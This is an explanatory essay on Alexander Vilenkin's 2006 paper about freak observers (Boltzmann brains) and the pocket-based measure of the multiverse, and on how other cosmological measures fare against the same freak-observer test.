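# Vilenkin's "Freak Observers and the Measure of the Multiverse"

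## Freak observers and why they seem to outnumber us

*Freak observers and the measure of the multiverse* is a six-page paper by Alexander Vilenkin, a cosmologist at Tufts University. He posted it in November 2006, and the *Journal of High Energy Physics* published it in January 2007. A freak observer, or Boltzmann brain, is an observer that forms by a chance fluctuation in otherwise empty space, without evolving. Several standard assumptions of modern cosmology together seem to imply that freak observers vastly outnumber ordinary ones, which evolved after a hot big bang. Vilenkin asks why, in that case, we are not freak observers ourselves.

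Vilenkin's answer concerns how observers are counted. If the universe produces infinitely many observers of both kinds, comparing their numbers requires a measure, a rule for turning infinite numbers of events into finite relative probabilities. Physicists had proposed several by 2006. The paper defends one that Vilenkin had helped to devise, the pocket-based measure. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel had just argued that physicists should discard it because it makes freak observers the overwhelming majority.

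### De Sitter space and its temperature

The freak observer problem starts with the accelerating expansion of the universe. The simplest explanation for this acceleration is a constant vacuum energy, the energy of empty space itself. Its density today is about three times that of matter. Matter thins out as space expands but vacuum energy does not, so in another ten billion years or so the vacuum will dominate completely. The universe will then become de Sitter space, which is empty and expands exponentially at a rate H given by H² = 8πGρ/3, where ρ is the vacuum energy density and G is Newton's constant. A comoving volume, whose boundaries expand with the universe, will grow as exp(3Ht). Some recent work disputes this forecast, but according to *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) the evidence still seems to point to a de Sitter future.

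Every observer in de Sitter space has a horizon, and no signal from beyond it will ever reach them. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977 that these observers would also detect thermal radiation at a temperature T = H/2π, in units where the speed of light, Planck's constant and Boltzmann's constant equal one. Vilenkin puts this temperature at about 10⁻²⁹ K for our universe. De Simone, Guth and colleagues give a more exact figure of 2.3×10⁻³⁰ K in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008).

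In a gas at a steady temperature, the molecules occasionally fall by chance into an unusually ordered arrangement, and the average wait grows exponentially with how unusual the arrangement is. By the same reasoning, an object of mass M forms in de Sitter space at a rate of order exp(−M/T), where T is the temperature of the space. T is constant because H is constant, and de Sitter space looks the same at every place and time, so the rate per unit of spacetime volume (a volume of space multiplied by a length of time) is also constant. This rate is extremely small, but the argument works for any nonzero rate.

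The idea goes back to the 1890s, when Ludwig Boltzmann considered whether the observed universe might be one giant thermal fluctuation. He credited the suggestion to his "old assistant" Dr. Schuetz, as Don Page recalls in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007). But a much smaller fluctuation could produce the same observations and would be far more probable. Andreas Albrecht calls this Boltzmann's "efficient fluctuation" problem in *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*. According to Vilenkin, Martin Rees was the first to discuss disembodied brains in this connection, in a 1997 book.

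The modern version dates from 2002, when Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treated the region inside a de Sitter horizon as a sealed box of gas. The box has a finite entropy S, so its contents repeatedly return close to an earlier state, after a time of order exp(S). Vilenkin credits the name "Boltzmann's brains" to a 2004 paper by Albrecht and Sorbo, *Can the universe afford inflation?*, in which the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is "simply your brain", memories included. Albrecht and Sorbo write that the paradox is "sometimes called" by that name and cite a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, so the name may predate their paper.

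### How long the wait is

A 1 kg brain has a rest energy of 9×10¹⁶ joules, and the thermal energy at 2.3×10⁻³⁰ K is about 3.2×10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the first by the second gives an exponent of about 2.8×10⁶⁹. Vilenkin's rounder temperature would give 6.5×10⁶⁸. In principle, the rate should also be multiplied by the number of microscopic arrangements that would count as the same brain, but for a kilogram of atoms this changes the exponent by at most about 2×10²⁷, which is negligible.

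The first brain in a region the size of one horizon would therefore take about exp(3×10⁶⁹) Hubble times to appear, where a Hubble time is 1/H, or some 16 billion years. In a comoving volume, the first brain would appear much sooner because the volume keeps gaining new horizon-sized regions. After a time t, the expected number of brains in it is of order exp(3Ht) × exp(−3×10⁶⁹). This number reaches one when 3Ht equals 3×10⁶⁹, after about 10⁶⁹ Hubble times, and then grows twentyfold with every further Hubble time.

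Published rates vary enormously, partly because physicists disagree about what should count as a brain and partly because they consider different vacua. (A vacuum here is a stable or long-lived lowest-energy state of the fields, with its own physical constants.) De Simone and colleagues get exp(−10⁸⁵) for a whole solar system. They get exp(−10⁴³) for a 1 kg brain in a much hotter vacuum with a horizon only a metre away, but tidal forces there would pull a human brain apart. In a vacuum gentle enough for a human brain to function, the rate falls to exp(−10⁵¹). If any device that reproduces a brain's thoughts counts, the theoretical maximum rate rises to exp(−N), where N is a few times 10¹⁶, though they doubt that more than a small fraction of vacua, if any, come near it. Page (2006), in *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, uses exp(−10⁴²) for "brief brains", which are momentary vacuum fluctuations,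 not thermal ones.

### Page's argument that the vacuum must decay

None of this spread matters to the conclusion that Page (2006) drew in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* He starts from the fact that our observations are orderly. A fluctuation that happens to produce an observer will far more often produce one with jumbled impressions than one with a coherent picture of stars and galaxies. De Simone and colleagues put the point as a matter of prediction. Among infinitely many freaks, infinitely many would share a given person's memories at a given moment, and almost all of those would find their next observation incoherent. A theory in which freaks dominate thus predicts that the world is about to stop making sense, and it keeps on making sense. (This step takes us to be typical observers, an assumption that some physicists reject.)

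Page then counts observers within a fixed comoving volume. Stars burn for a limited time, so the volume will only ever contain finitely many ordinary observers. Freaks, however, form at a constant rate in a space that grows without limit, and any nonzero rate multiplied by an infinite spacetime volume gives an infinite number of them. Ordered observations would therefore be absurdly rare unless something cut the future short. Page suggests vacuum decay, in which a small bubble forms by quantum tunnelling, expands at practically the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

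Let A be the rate at which such bubbles form per unit of spacetime volume. A point in spacetime survives if no bubble has formed in its past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached it. The probability of that is exp(−AV), where V is the spacetime volume of the cone. At late times in de Sitter space V grows by 4π/3H³ per unit of time, so the chance of survival falls as exp(−4πAt/3H³), while the comoving volume grows as exp(3Ht). The expected amount of surviving spacetime stays finite only if the decay outruns the growth:

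A > 9H⁴/4π.

Data from 2006 put 1/H, the e-folding time in which distances grow by a factor of about 2.7, at 16 billion years, plus or minus two. Using the slowest expansion he thought the data allowed, Page found that the universe's half-life, counted from today, must be below 19 billion years. The central values give 15.7 billion. Even at the minimum decay rate, the universe had at least a 4% chance of ending before now. The chance that all seven billion people on Earth die at once this way is about one in a billion per century, which amounts to an expected seven deaths per century.

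In an earlier paper, Page assumed that the universe ends at a definite time, which allowed it to last about 10⁶⁰ years. The limit is much tighter if the universe decays through bubbles that form at random, because the regions that escape the bubbles, however few, still contain an infinite expected number of freak observers if they grow fast enough.

Page himself had doubts about the conclusion. Under one decay mechanism from string theory, the mass of the gravitino (a hypothetical particle) would have to lie within a range 0.6% wide, and he saw no reason why it should. He also suggested that the acceleration might come from a slowly changing field instead of a constant vacuum energy, or that counting observers in a comoving volume might be wrong if space is infinite. Vilenkin found the conclusion "drastic" and thought the analysis had to take inflation into account.

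### Why eternal inflation calls for a measure

Inflation is a burst of accelerated expansion that cosmologists think came before the hot big bang. In most models it is eternal, meaning that it ends in some places but never everywhere, because the inflating space grows faster than it decays. Where it ends, a pocket universe forms. This is a region that has a new vacuum and is infinite when seen from inside. In this picture, we live in one of these pockets.

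High-energy bubbles can also form in the cold, empty future of our own vacuum and start inflation again. They may be much rarer than freak brains, but a brain is only one observer, while each bubble leads to infinitely many pockets with infinitely many ordinary observers in each. The argument that ordinary observers therefore outnumber freaks, which Vilenkin notes Andrei Linde had independently suggested, is inconclusive. The new pockets also have empty futures with infinitely many freaks in them, and a ratio of two infinities has no definite value until someone fixes the order of counting.

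Page illustrates the difficulty with imaginary people who live a hundred lucid years and then trillions of senile ones. Their senile observations are infrequent and muddled, but outnumber the lucid ones over a lifetime, so most observations are muddled if we count over whole lives. Now suppose the population grows so fast that the young make most of the observations at any moment. Most observations are then lucid if we count moment by moment, even though both counts cover the same people and observations. If the population eventually died out, the sum over moments would have to equal the sum over lives, but the two counts can differ if the population grows forever. Page's point was that a way of counting that favours ordinary observers may be no more natural than one that favours freaks.

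Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and it affects every prediction about what observers in an eternally inflating universe should see. Freak observers provide a way to test proposed measures, because a measure under which they outnumber ordinary observers conflicts with our orderly experience. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the problem as unsolved.

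### Whether freak observers form at all

The argument so far assumes that de Sitter space produces brains. Gott (2008), in *Boltzmann Brains*, denies that it produces thermal ones. The radiation in de Sitter space comes from the horizon, and each observer has a different horizon. Two observers who pass each other at speed detect different photons, so a brain that one of them found in the radiation would be absent for the other. Gott compares this with an atom accelerating through ordinary flat, empty space, which also detects thermal radiation and might in principle detect a brain. Nobody counts such brains as inhabitants of flat space. He holds that something is real only if all observers can agree on it. They can agree that a detector has absorbed a photon, but not that the brain exists, so he concludes that one "may see" a thermal brain but "cannot be one".

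Gott's argument doesn't rule out a second way of making brains, quantum tunnelling, which can put a brain's mass into de Sitter space and change the geometry for everyone. Gott accepts that these brains are real. He argues that ordinary observers heavily outnumber them, since tunnelling can also restart inflation and so add infinitely many ordinary observers at once. But this requires comparing infinities, which raises the measure problem again. He also offers a practical test, which is to wait ten seconds and see whether you are still there. Most freaks would fail, but a freak could form with the memory of having just passed.

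Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) raise a more far-reaching objection in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*. They think the word "fluctuation" has misled people. The molecules in a warm gas move about and, given time, will form rare arrangements, but a quantum system in its lowest-energy state does not change with time. Physicists speak of "vacuum fluctuations" because properties such as the position of a particle on a spring have no sharp value in that state. Someone who measures the particle's position has an even chance of finding it on the right, but the particle does not hop from side to side when nobody is measuring it.

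They argue that the de Sitter vacuum is just as static. A detector left in it would reach equilibrium and stop changing. An observation requires an apparatus that is out of equilibrium and surroundings that carry away a record of the result, and the vacuum contains neither. So although a hypothetical measurement would have a nonzero chance of finding a brain, no brain ever comes into existence. Freak observers also have little chance to form before the vacuum state is reached, because each horizon-sized region settles down on a timescale set by the Hubble time, which is far shorter than the time a brain takes to form.

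The argument depends on the Many-Worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state is a complete description of reality. Even under that interpretation, it is open to an objection from Seth Lloyd, which Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015) discuss in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*. Lloyd's point is that the same unchanging state can also be described consistently as a set of histories in which things do happen, and some of those histories could contain freak brains. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack reply that the existence of such a description does not make the events real, but they offer their own criterion for what is real only as a tentative conjecture.

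The threat from freak observers also depends on how many independent quantum states the universe has available. If the region inside our horizon is a complete system with an entropy of about 10¹²³, the number is finite. Disturbances that reach the horizon then eventually return, the recurrences that Dyson and colleagues described occur, and Boddy and colleagues agree that freaks are a real danger. If our vacuum belongs to a larger theory that also has a vacuum with zero energy, the number is infinite and they expect the stillness to last. On that view, the vacuum need not decay nearly as fast as Page required. Even the finite case is now open to dispute, since *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* describes models with finite entropy and no recurrences. It also points out that no experiment could observe a recurrence even in principle, but this is less help because the freak-observer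 problem concerns what a theory implies about our own observations, whether or not anyone can observe a recurrence.

If the vacuum cannot produce a brain, it cannot produce a bubble of higher energy either, and Boddy and colleagues conclude that eternal inflation is much less common than cosmologists suppose. Their argument would remove both the freak observers and the bubbles whose ordinary observers were supposed to outnumber them. Vilenkin, writing eight years earlier, assumed that both occur and looked for his answer in the rule for counting observers.

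## The pocket-based measure and Vilenkin's repair

The obvious way to compare vacua in an eternally inflating universe is to measure how much space each one fills at a given moment, but the result depends on how spacetime is sliced into moments. The total volume grows exponentially, so at any time a large part of it lies in newly formed pockets, and a slightly different slice includes a different set of them. Vilenkin points out in his September 2006 review, *A measure of the multiverse*, that general relativity does not favour any one slicing.

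In 2005, Garriga, Schwartz-Perlov and colleagues, in *Probabilities in the inflationary multiverse*, suggested counting pockets instead of volume. Vilenkin was one of the four authors. Their measure is a product of two factors:

P_j = p_j f_j.

Here P_j is the probability that an observer picked at random lives in a pocket of type j, where j labels the vacuum inside the pocket. The factor p_j is the abundance of such pockets, and the factor f_j is the relative number of observers in each.

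### How the two factors work

There are infinitely many pockets of every type, so the fraction that are type j depends on the order in which we count them. Vilenkin compares this to asking what fraction of whole numbers are odd. In the usual order the answer is a half, but in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, it is two thirds. The pocket-based measure counts the largest pockets first.

To define the size of a pocket, imagine scattering particles over a patch of inflating space and letting them drift freely. Their paths, called geodesics, spread apart as space expands, and many of them run into pockets. The paths that enter a given pocket all started in some small part of the original patch, and the size of that part is the pocket's comoving size. Pockets that form later have smaller comoving sizes, because by then the paths are further apart and fewer of them enter. Only finitely many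 pockets are larger than some small size ε. We can therefore work out what fraction of those are of type j, and then let ε shrink to zero:

p_j = lim N_j(>ε) / N(>ε), as ε → 0.

N_j(>ε) is the number of type-j pockets larger than ε, and N(>ε) is the number of pockets of all types.

If one vacuum decays directly into several others, their abundances are proportional to the decay rates, as one would expect. If there are only two vacua and each decays into the other, both have an abundance of one half. Garriga and colleagues give a more surprising example, in which a vacuum F decays into A or I, and I later decays into B. If F decays faster than I, the ratio of A pockets to B pockets is zero, because each I pocket keeps inflating and producing B pockets after F has largely gone.

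The factor f_j needs a sample volume, since every pocket that has any observers has infinitely many. The sample has to be comparable from one pocket to another, even though pockets expand at different rates. Garriga and colleagues use the fact that all pockets look alike just after they form, when their scale factor a(τ), which tracks how much they have expanded, simply equals the time τ since formation. They take a region of the same size R in every pocket at that early stage, let it expand with the pocket, and count all the observers who ever arise in it:

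f_j ∝ R³ ∫ n_j(τ) a_j(τ)³ dτ,

where n_j is the number of observers produced per unit of physical volume per unit of time. The integral runs from shortly after the pocket forms to the infinite future. R is the same for all pockets, so it drops out when we compare them.

If we count only ordinary observers, f_j is roughly Z_j³ times the number who evolve per unit of volume once inflation inside the pocket has ended. Z_j is the factor by which distances grow during that inflation, so the measure strongly favours pockets that inflate for longer. This later counted against the measure because, as De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) point out in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, it leads to a preference for extreme density fluctuations.

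Suppose there are two types of pocket. Type 1 makes up 90% of all pockets and produces one observer per sample volume, while type 2 makes up 10% and produces a hundred. The products p_j f_j are 0.9 and 10. A randomly picked observer therefore has about an 8% chance of living in a type 1 pocket and a 92% chance of living in a type 2 pocket.

Vilenkin argued that a satisfactory measure should not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the choice of a time coordinate, or on how inflation began. The pocket count meets both requirements because, as ε shrinks, almost all the pockets counted formed very late, and eternal inflation settles into the same late behaviour whatever its starting point, provided every vacuum can eventually be reached from every other. A method due to Easther, Lim and Martin, which counts the pockets crossed by randomly chosen paths, gives the same abundances. Vilenkin found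 this reassuring but still called the measure "just a proposal". A rule that gave every vacuum the same abundance would also meet both requirements, so they don't determine the measure uniquely.

### Bousso and Freivogel's objection

Bousso and Freivogel, in *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse*, considered this measure the state of the art among those that try to describe the whole multiverse. They argued that it fails all the same. Their argument runs as follows:

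1. By Page's argument, if a vacuum allows observers and decays too slowly to stop its own expansion, any comoving region in it will contain infinitely many freaks but only finitely many ordinary observers.
2. The measure gives each vacuum a finite abundance and multiplies this by the number of observers in a comoving region.
3. The factor f_j is therefore infinite for every vacuum that allows observers and inflates forever. Vacua that do not inflate forever get a probability of zero, and in those that do, an observer is infinitely more likely to be a freak than not.
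4. We are typical observers, and we are not freaks.

So either the measure is wrong, or no vacuum that allows observers inflates forever. Bousso and Freivogel found the second option very hard to believe. In one simplified model of the many vacua of string theory, our vacuum has a lifetime of order exp(10¹⁰). To shorten this to ten billion years, the upper exponent would have to drop from 10 to about 3. They saw no realistic way to do this without giving up the model's explanation of why the vacuum energy is so small.

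A defender of the pocket-based measure cannot appeal to Page's doubts about counting observers in a comoving volume, because the definition of f_j already uses such a volume. Bousso and Freivogel expected the same problem in any measure of the whole multiverse that gives finite abundances to vacua with positive energy, though they could not prove it. Their solution was to count only what a single observer could ever reach.

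### The subtraction

Vilenkin agreed that the 2005 formulation had ignored freak observers and was therefore incomplete. But in his view, the measure gives "meaningless infinite answers" once freaks are included, so it predicts nothing, including that freaks dominate. In the integral for f_j, the production rate n_j levels off at a constant while the volume a³ grows exponentially, so the total is infinite. The high-energy bubbles that form inside the pocket also add infinitely many observers, both ordinary and freak.

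In the example with two pocket types, suppose we stop counting when every sample volume has also produced a million freaks. The yields are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, so the probabilities become 90% for type 1 and 10% for type 2. The hundredfold difference in ordinary observers now barely affects these probabilities, and only about one observer in 92,000 is ordinary. If only type 1 produces freaks, say because type 2 pockets collapse early, the probability of living in type 2 falls to about one in 90,000 and keeps falling the longer we count. This is step 3 of the objection.

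Vilenkin's remedy is to replace the production rate in the integral with

ñ_j(τ) = n_j(τ) − n_j(eq),

where n_j(eq) is the constant rate at which equilibrium fluctuations in the vacuum produce observers. In the example, this removes the million freaks from each sample volume, or however many there are when we stop. The yields go back to 1 and 100, and the probabilities to 8% and 92%.

Vilenkin proposes that p_j should count whatever forms in the vacuum at a constant rate, and that f_j should count the observers who arise afterwards through non-equilibrium processes, such as the burning of stars. This makes good sense for bubbles that form inside other bubbles, because p_j already counts them as pockets in their own right. Including their observers in the parent pocket's f_j would count those observers twice. But the original p_j counts only pockets, so subtracting freak observers from f_j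 removes them from the calculation altogether unless p_j is extended to include them.

### Freaks as fluctuations of weight one

Vilenkin makes that extension when he puts his proposal "slightly differently". He treats freaks and bubbles both as fluctuations, and f_j weights each by the number of observers that result from it. An isolated freak has a weight of 1, and a huge fluctuation that produces many freaks has a larger but still finite weight. A bubble whose vacuum allows life has an infinite weight, because it leads to infinitely many ordinary observers. Freaks may form far more often than bubbles, but the bubble's infinite weight outweighs any finite difference in rates. Page's *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* lists this among eleven possible solutions to the freak-observer problem and describes it as lumping freak brains with bubble formation.

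In *Sinks in the Landscape, Boltzmann Brains, and the Cosmological Constant Problem*, Linde makes an argument he calls very similar to Vilenkin's. He distinguishes the production of structures from the production of life within them. Thermal fluctuations may produce galaxies or planets more often than they produce bubbles, but only by a finite factor, and each bubble contains infinitely many observers. Linde is more cautious than Vilenkin and presents this as a way the pocket-based measure might solve the problem.

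The subtraction and the weighting lead to the same probabilities, but they treat R differently. Suppose freaks are a billion times as abundant as pockets in the example. They contribute 10⁹ × 1 to the total, and the pockets contribute 0.9R³ + 10R³. If R is 1, almost all observers are freaks. If R is a million, only about one observer in eleven billion is a freak, and as R goes to infinity the proportion goes to zero. The split between the two types of pocket stays at 8% and 92% whatever the value of R. So R made no difference when we were only comparing pockets, but it now determines the proportion of freaks, and Vilenkin has to take it to infinity. One can defend this on the grounds that pockets really are infinite, but it is an extra step that the subtraction does not need.

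The weighting also cannot replace the subtraction. If a bubble's weight included the freaks in its empty future, it would still be infinite, but we could not use it to infer which kind of observer we should expect to be. Vilenkin gets his result because he includes only the observers who arise out of equilibrium, the same restriction that the subtraction imposes.

### Is it fair to leave freaks out?

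Vilenkin raises this question himself. He says that in inflationary cosmology galaxies come from quantum fluctuations, as freaks do, so human beings may share the "fuzzy quantum origin" of freaks and that origin is not enough to distinguish them. He relies instead on the difference between equilibrium and non-equilibrium. Equilibrium fluctuations are random and uncaused, whereas evolved observers result from an earlier event, the formation of their bubble.

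This difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should affect who gets counted. P_j is meant to be the probability for an observer picked at random, and a freak with human memories would seem to be an observer however it came about. Garriga and colleagues had themselves rejected an alternative formula in 2005 because it broke their starting assumption that all members of the reference class carry equal weight. The reference class is the set of observers among whom we take ourselves to be typical. The subtraction is consistent with that assumption only if the reference class excludes freaks, and Vilenkin does not argue that it should.

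Gott similarly objects that if it doesn't matter that a bubble's ordinary observers appear long after the bubble forms, it shouldn't matter that its freaks appear later still, and it is unclear where the counting should stop. Vilenkin counts only later observers who arise out of equilibrium, which Gott says "seems unfair" to the freaks. Gott adds that the isolated freak did not arise out of equilibrium either, so by the same rule its weight should perhaps be 0 instead of 1. This would not change Vilenkin's result, since both numbers are negligible next to infinity. But it is inconsistent to count a freak as one observer when we treat it as a fluctuation in its own right and as none when it forms in the distant future of a bubble whose weight we are calculating.

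Gott nevertheless thinks the argument can be saved. He holds that thermal brains are not real, so the only real freaks are those that form by quantum tunnelling. A tunnelling event that produces a brain adds one freak, while one that starts inflation adds infinitely many ordinary observers, and the thermal brains that would later appear in its empty regions don't count. Both kinds of event are exponentially rare, but the ratio of their rates is finite. Gott suggests that, if inflation starts near the highest density that known physics can describe, a 10 kg seed of inflation might form about as often as a 10 kg brain.

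Gott's version still needs a rule about where to stop counting. The new inflating region will eventually have empty regions of its own, and real brains will tunnel into existence there. Gott leaves these out by asking what each event would add if no further tunnelling occurred. This is fairer than Vilenkin's rule because it leaves out both later bubbles and later brains. But it gives only what each event adds, so concluding that ordinary observers outnumber freaks in the universe as a whole would again require comparing two infinite totals.

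The result also depends on the type of inflation. Gott assumes that inflation ends when a field rolls gradually downhill, so one event is enough to produce infinitely many pockets. If each pocket had to form by another tunnelling event, he would have to compare events in two different infinite regions, which he accepts is more complicated.

### Gaps that Vilenkin acknowledged

Vilenkin ends his paper with several open issues. The measure assumes that bubbles never collide, but in general they can, and walls then form between their different vacua. It also does not apply directly to models in which pockets form by quantum diffusion, where inflation ends through random fluctuations in a field rather than tunnelling. Garriga and colleagues had sketched an extension to such models. Vilenkin also assumes that bubbles forming inside a pocket while its stars still shine disturb only a small part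 of it, and he expects that accounting for them would change f_j only slightly.

Freaks who form out of equilibrium are the most awkward case. Soon after a pocket forms, its matter is hotter than the final temperature of the vacuum and its fields are still changing, so freaks are likely to form faster than the equilibrium rate. The subtraction removes only the equilibrium rate, so the excess stays in f_j. Vilenkin expects these freaks to be very few compared with ordinary observers, because the excess decreases with time.

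The excess has to fall faster than exp(−3Hτ) for the integral to be finite, because the volume grows as exp(3Hτ). Ordinary observers meet this condition, since a region eventually stops producing them after its stars burn out. The density of leftover matter, however, falls as exp(−3Hτ). If the excess were proportional to that density, each sample volume would gain the same number of extra freaks per unit time, and f_j would again be infinite. Vilenkin does not say how fast the excess falls, and he leaves the early production of freaks and bubbles for further study.

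In August 2008, De Simone, Vilenkin and colleagues wrote that the pocket-based measure "seems to suffer from the Boltzmann brain problem". They gave no reason in that passage, so it is unclear whether Vilenkin had lost confidence in his repair or whether they meant the measure in its original form.

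## How other measures fare on the same test

Bousso and Freivogel used freak observers to argue against a single measure. Within two years cosmologists were testing other measures in the same way, and in 2008 De Simone and colleagues stated the test as a general rule for excluding measures. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007) had already argued for this approach. It proposed that, until a fundamental theory supplies the measure, physicists should treat measures like any other hypothesis by writing down simple ones, working out what they predict and dropping any that conflict with observation. Two measures often give exponentially different answers, so even a rough test can be decisive.

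| Measure | What it counts | Condition for few freaks | Main other difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diamond | Events within reach of one observer's path | Every vacuum decays before it makes freaks | The result depends on how the universe began |
| Proper-time cutoff | Events before a fixed clock time | None for late freaks, but early ones dominate | Extreme preference for young regions |
| Stationary measure | The same, with the clock reset for each outcome | Some vacuum with life forms fast enough | Possible preference for extreme density fluctuations |
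| Scale-factor cutoff | Events before a fixed amount of expansion | Every vacuum decays faster than it makes freaks | Odds that shift while one sleeps |

### Counting what one observer can reach

A causal diamond is the region of spacetime that can both receive signals from an early point on one observer's path and send signals to a late point on it. In de Sitter space it is essentially the inside of the horizon, which stays the same size forever. Page needed the vacuum to decay within a few Hubble times because later bubbles can never catch up with the expansion. Vacuum decay is much more effective inside a diamond, where a single bubble is enough because it soon fills everything out to the horizon.

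The vacuum therefore only has to decay before its first freak appears, which takes a time of about exp(ER), where E is the brain's energy and R is the horizon radius. For a 1 kg brain in our vacuum, this replaces Page's limit of 20 billion years with roughly exp(10⁶⁹) years. The limit is shorter in vacua with smaller horizons. In Bousso and Freivogel's example of a 100 kg observer in a vacuum with a horizon one metre away, the exponent is 10⁴⁵.

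A vacuum that lasts too long usually does so by an enormous margin. Freivogel and Lippert (2008), in *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space*, suppose that our vacuum lasts for about its recurrence time. The region inside our horizon would then produce about 10²² Earths in the ordinary way and exp(10¹²³) by fluctuation.

The drawback of the causal diamond measure is that its result depends on where the observer's path begins. Linde studied this in a model with one high-energy vacuum and one low-energy vacuum, using a comoving count that he found to be equivalent to the causal diamond. If the path begins in the high vacuum, ordinary observers outnumber freaks as long as the low vacuum decays faster than it produces freaks. If it begins in the low vacuum, it has to jump up to the high vacuum before it can pass through another hot big bang. A freak is far more likely than such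 a jump, so freaks outnumber ordinary observers however quickly the low vacuum decays. The measure therefore passes the test only if combined with a suitable theory of how the universe began.

This measure may also fail on other grounds. In 2007 Bousso and colleagues thought it predicted the vacuum energy better than any rival. But Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021), in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, list a version of it, the causal-patch measure, among those that observation has excluded. They cite later work by Bousso, Freivogel and others, according to which it makes a negative vacuum energy overwhelmingly likely, whereas the observed value is positive.

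### Counting up to a fixed time

The proper-time cutoff, one of the oldest measures, uses clocks scattered over a patch of inflating space and left to drift. It counts everything that happens before the clocks read t, then takes t to infinity. The total volume grows at the rate of the fastest-expanding vacuum, which in string theory may have a Hubble time close to the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Nearly all pockets are therefore very new at any cutoff, and freak observers in old, empty ones add little to the count. Linde concluded in 2006 that this "completely solves the problem".

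The same growth causes a worse problem. For every region that has reached the age of 13.7 billion years by the cutoff, Bousso and colleagues find about exp(10⁶⁰) that have reached 13 billion. Observers who arise even a minute later are vastly outnumbered, so the typical observer would be a chance fluctuation in the hot early universe, which they call a "Boltzmann baby". The measure eliminates the freak observers of the distant future, but those that form in the first moments after each big bang dominate instead. It also predicts background radiation much hotter than the observed 2.7 K.

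*Stationary Measure in the Multiverse* (Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki, 2008) proposes a measure meant to limit freak observers as a proper-time cutoff does, but without penalizing events that take longer to appear. Under a proper-time cutoff, the number of every kind of event eventually grows at the same rate, but kinds that take longer to appear start later and so are fewer by an enormous factor. The stationary measure cancels that factor by counting time for each kind from when its steady growth begins. Old pockets still gain nothing from their unlimited futures, because their slow local growth doesn't affect the overall rate. For our vacuum, Linde and colleagues find fewer than exp(−10⁴⁰) freak observers per ordinary observer.

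This measure only requires the highest-energy vacua to tunnel to at least one vacuum suitable for life at a rate above exp(−10²⁰), which Linde and colleagues think likely. It does not require every vacuum to decay before it makes freak observers. Its weak point is that, to avoid an incorrect prediction for the background radiation, Linde and colleagues have to reset the clock separately for every distinguishable history, down to each pattern of density fluctuations. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) wrote that he could not find in their work a simple, well-defined change that reconciles the proper-time cutoff with observation.

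### The scale-factor cutoff

By 2008 Vilenkin was working with a different clock. The scale-factor cutoff also follows drifting particles, but it measures time by how far they have spread apart:

t = ln a,

where a is the factor by which distances have grown since the start. In one unit of this time, volumes grow about twentyfold, whether that takes a tiny fraction of a second in a high-energy vacuum or 16 billion years in the future of ours. We count everything before a cutoff and then let the cutoff go to infinity. Fast-expanding vacua gain no advantage, so the preference for youth is mild. In the comparison between 13 and 13.7 billion years, the factor is about 1.2 instead of exp(10⁶⁰).

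The clock needs adjustment in places like galaxies, where matter has stopped spreading apart. De Simone and colleagues discuss several adjustments and find that the choice makes essentially no difference to the comparison with freak observers.

To make that comparison, let s be the share of the total volume that a given vacuum occupies. Let κ be the fraction of this volume that decays per unit of scale-factor time, and let κ_BB be the number of freaks that form per horizon-sized volume in the same time. At late times the relative shares settle down, so the volume flowing into the vacuum almost exactly balances the volume decaying out of it, which is κs. Ordinary observers live only for a while after a region forms, so their number is proportional to this inflow. Freaks can form anywhere in the vacuum at any time, so their number is proportional to κ_BB s. The share s cancels:

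freaks / ordinary observers ≈ κ_BB / κ.

Suppose that in each unit of time a vacuum loses a millionth of its volume and produces one freak per billion horizon volumes. Every billion horizon volumes then gain a thousand new ones from other vacua. If each new volume yields one ordinary observer, ordinary observers outnumber freaks by a thousand to one. The ratio is finite, unlike Page's, because new pockets multiply as fast as old regions expand, as in his example of a growing population.

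The formula leaves out the number of ordinary observers per region because the rates are so extreme that De Simone and colleagues treat any factor between exp(−10¹⁴) and exp(10¹⁴) as roughly one. Even if life had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving in a region the size of our observable universe, the conclusion would be the same.

This is also why the condition κ_BB < κ must hold in every vacuum that can host freaks. String theory may have 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, but that factor is also negligible by this standard. A single vacuum that decays too slowly could produce enough freaks to vastly outnumber the ordinary observers in all the others. However, De Simone and colleagues show that the condition is necessary only if ordinary jumps and decays connect the vacua in a fairly simple way.

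The slowest-decaying vacuum, called the dominant vacuum, has to meet a stricter condition. It fills most of the volume, and the other vacua get their volume from it through extremely rare upward jumps. Freaks in the dominant vacuum would have to be rarer than those jumps, which happen about once per recurrence time. It is practically impossible for freaks to form that rarely if they can form there, so the measure passes the test only if the dominant vacuum cannot produce them. De Simone and colleagues think this is plausible because the dominant vacuum probably has such low energy, and particle physics so unlike ours, that complex structures cannot exist there.

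### Whether vacua decay fast enough

De Simone and colleagues use string-theory estimates to put the decay rate of our own vacuum at at least about exp(−10⁶⁰). This is far higher than the rate at which 1 kg freak brains form, about exp(−3×10⁶⁹). Only freak observers lighter than about a microgram could form faster than our vacuum decays.

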